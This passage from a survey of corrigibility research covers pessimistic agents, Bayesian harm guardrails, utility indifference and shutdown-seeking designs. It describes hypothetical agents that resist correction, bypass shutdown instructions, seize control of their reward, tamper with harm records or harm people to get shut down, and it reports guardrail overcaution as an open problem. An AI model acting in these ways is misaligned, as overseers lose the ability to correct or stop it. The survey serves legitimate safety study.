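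Russell's reply therefore shows that fading deference does little harm if learning succeeds. Carey stresses that an off switch is meant to stop the system when everything else has failed, including the learning. Yudkowsky accepts that a perfect learning rule could produce an agent that pursues the right goal, but he argues that if the designers made a mistake in the rule, the agent would not let them correct it.

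### A pessimist with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealized agent that asks for help less and less but keeps part of its caution. Its uncertainty set contains models of the world, which predict the next observation and reward from the whole history. The agent updates the models' probabilities by Bayes' rule, then adds models to the set in descending order of probability until their total exceeds a level β. It plans for the worst model in the set. If the probabilities are 0.6, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05, an agent with β = 0.8 considers two models and one with β = 0.9 considers three.

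A pessimistic agent like this would not explore on its own, so it can ask a mentor, such as a human or a policy already known to be safe, to choose an action for it. To decide whether to ask, the agent randomly draws one model of the world and one of the mentor from its current beliefs, then calculates the value the mentor would achieve in that world. It asks the mentor if that value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. For example, if the mentor would achieve 0.7, the agent's worst case is 0.5 and the margin is uniform between 0 and 2, the agent asks with probability 0.1. It also asks whenever every available plan has a worst-case value of zero.

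Requests become rare because each one provides data about what the mentor does and what happens next. The models that keep a high probability increasingly match the true model's predictions about the policies in use, and the agent learns to get at least as much reward as the mentor. The gap that triggers a request then disappears. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of asking goes to zero, but they have no bound on how long this takes.

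Their safety result concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event that a sufficiently simple program could recognize, the agent never causes it for the first time by its own choice, with probability at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c w),

where w is the prior probability of the true model. The constant c comes from a second model, a twin of the true one. The twin makes the same predictions until the event happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. Its prior probability is c times w.

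As long as the event has not happened, both models explain the data equally well, so no observation changes the ratio of their probabilities. If β is close enough to 1, the twin stays among the models the agent considers. Any plan that causes the event then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or asks the mentor. The designers do not have to describe the event or even think of it in advance.

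This caution still depends on ignorance, but safe experience cannot remove that ignorance. However, the agent has to be extremely pessimistic. For example, if w = 0.01 and c = 0.001, a 95 percent guarantee requires β = 0.9999995. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long time first, which raises the probability of the true model. If that probability reaches 0.9, β can fall to about 0.99996.

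The same reasoning makes the agent avoid beneficial events that have never happened, such as the first use of a new medical treatment. The agent also stops protecting against an event once that event has occurred, even if the mentor caused it. The proofs require the true model to be on the agent's list and rewards to stay above some positive minimum. The calculations are feasible only for very simple lists of models.

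Cohen and Hutter also suggest, without a proof, that pessimism could discourage an agent from seizing control of its own reward. Suppose operators type in the reward according to how satisfied they are. One model predicts reward from the operators' satisfaction, and another predicts it from whatever number is typed, no matter who types it. An ordinary Bayesian agent might take over the keyboard to find out which model is right. A pessimist that considers both models expects little reward from doing so, because the operators would be unhappy and the first model would therefore predict a low reward.

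### Bounding the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies similar reasoning to a guardrail, a program that checks an agent's actions before the agent takes them. The guardrail keeps a theory of the world if the theory's probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all more probable ones. It blocks an action if the chance of harm under any remaining theory exceeds a limit.

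| Theory | Probability | Share | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.90 |

With α = 0.05, the guardrail drops only theory D and bounds the chance of harm at 0.30. If the limit is 0.1, it blocks the action. A guardrail that averaged the four predictions would get 0.054 and allow the action.

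If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory stays in the set at all times, so the bound always holds. Bengio and colleagues do not require the data to be independent, which matters because an agent's actions influence what it observes.

Their test shows how much reward an agent can lose to this protection. The agent chose repeatedly among ten actions, and a reward above a threshold counted as an explosion that ended the episode. With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so the agent caused few explosions but earned little reward. With α close to 1, explosions were frequent, and the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions that had an even chance of causing one. Values in between worked about as well as simple averaging.

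The test used 1,024 theories with equal prior probabilities, so a 95 percent guarantee requires α below about 0.00005. The guarantee therefore probably applied only when the guardrail was too cautious to be useful. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem, along with the difficulty of computing the probabilities and the danger that the agent might learn to exploit errors in them.

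The guardrail still has reason to intervene as it learns, unlike the robot in the off-switch game, which loses its reason to defer to humans. More data can lower the bound where it overestimates the risk, but an action with a known 30 percent chance of harm stays blocked under a limit of 10 percent. The limit applies to each action separately, so 25 actions with independent 10 percent risks would have a 93 percent chance of causing harm at least once.

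A guardrail also needs accurate records of past harm. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when the system records it. Their predictions agree until someone tampers with the records, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same until then, as with Cohen and Hutter's twin models. If α is small enough, both theories very probably stay in the set. The guardrail can then try to prevent the first tampering, provided the theory about actual harm counts tampering as harmful.

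### Restraint that does not depend on ignorance

Other designs try to make an agent accept correction even if it has nothing left to learn. The simplest hard-codes obedience to a shutdown instruction. In Carey's game, the human can then order the safe action first and order a shutdown if the agent disobeys, which gives an average result of 0.9. But if the faulty agent can reach its goal by a route where the instruction has no effect, it takes that route and the losses return.

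Utility indifference is meant to remove an agent's motive for avoiding shutdown. If people press the shutdown button, the agent receives a compensating reward that makes its expected value the same as if they had not. It then has no reason to give up even a little reward to prevent the press. Soares and colleagues found that it also has no reason to do so to keep the button working, so it might build machines that ignore the button because they take slightly fewer resources to build.

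The compensation also distorts how the agent judges risks. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 for heads and nothing for tails, so its average value is 5. The agent can build a device that presses the shutdown button after tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, which is worth 10. Because the compensation makes a pressed button worth as much as an unpressed one, the agent values the whole plan at 10. It therefore builds the device and is shut down whenever the coin lands tails.

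In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Nayebi instead combines several utilities in a strict order of priority and proves that this guarantees corrigibility in a version of the off-switch game with private information. The agent does not have to be uncertain about what people want. If keeping the off switch working ranks above completing the task, an agent that knows the task is worth 100 still won't disable the switch to complete it.

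Older objections by Soares and colleagues apply to designs of this kind. An agent that preserves its shutdown mechanism above all else might use up resources checking it repeatedly. The designers also have to define what counts as a working switch, and an agent with a strong reason to avoid correction might find a way around the switch that their definition does not cover. A proof about the switch as defined would not rule out such a workaround.

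*Shutdown seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) proposes giving the agent shutdown as its goal. An agent that escaped human control would then switch itself off rather than harm people. Soares and colleagues had warned that an agent with a strong desire for shutdown, but no access to the shutdown button, might harm people so that they would press it. Goldstein considers this problem less serious than it appears.

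*The Oversight Game* addresses the different question of when people should intervene if they can check only some decisions. Its model does not rely on uncertainty about human preferences, and the agent does not try to learn them. The approach could help people use limited attention well, and it complements methods for learning preferences.

*The Veto Variable*, from September 2026, treats a possible human override as an obstacle to an agent whatever its goal. It acknowledges that the off-switch game is the strongest reply, since an uncertain agent can benefit from an override, but conjectures that most agents in practice have settled goals. It also describes AI researcher Paul Christiano's rival view that training which rewards deference and penalizes avoiding shutdown could make corrigibility stable. An agent trained this way might keep accepting correction after learning what people want,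 but designers would have to test whether it still did so in situations unlike its training.
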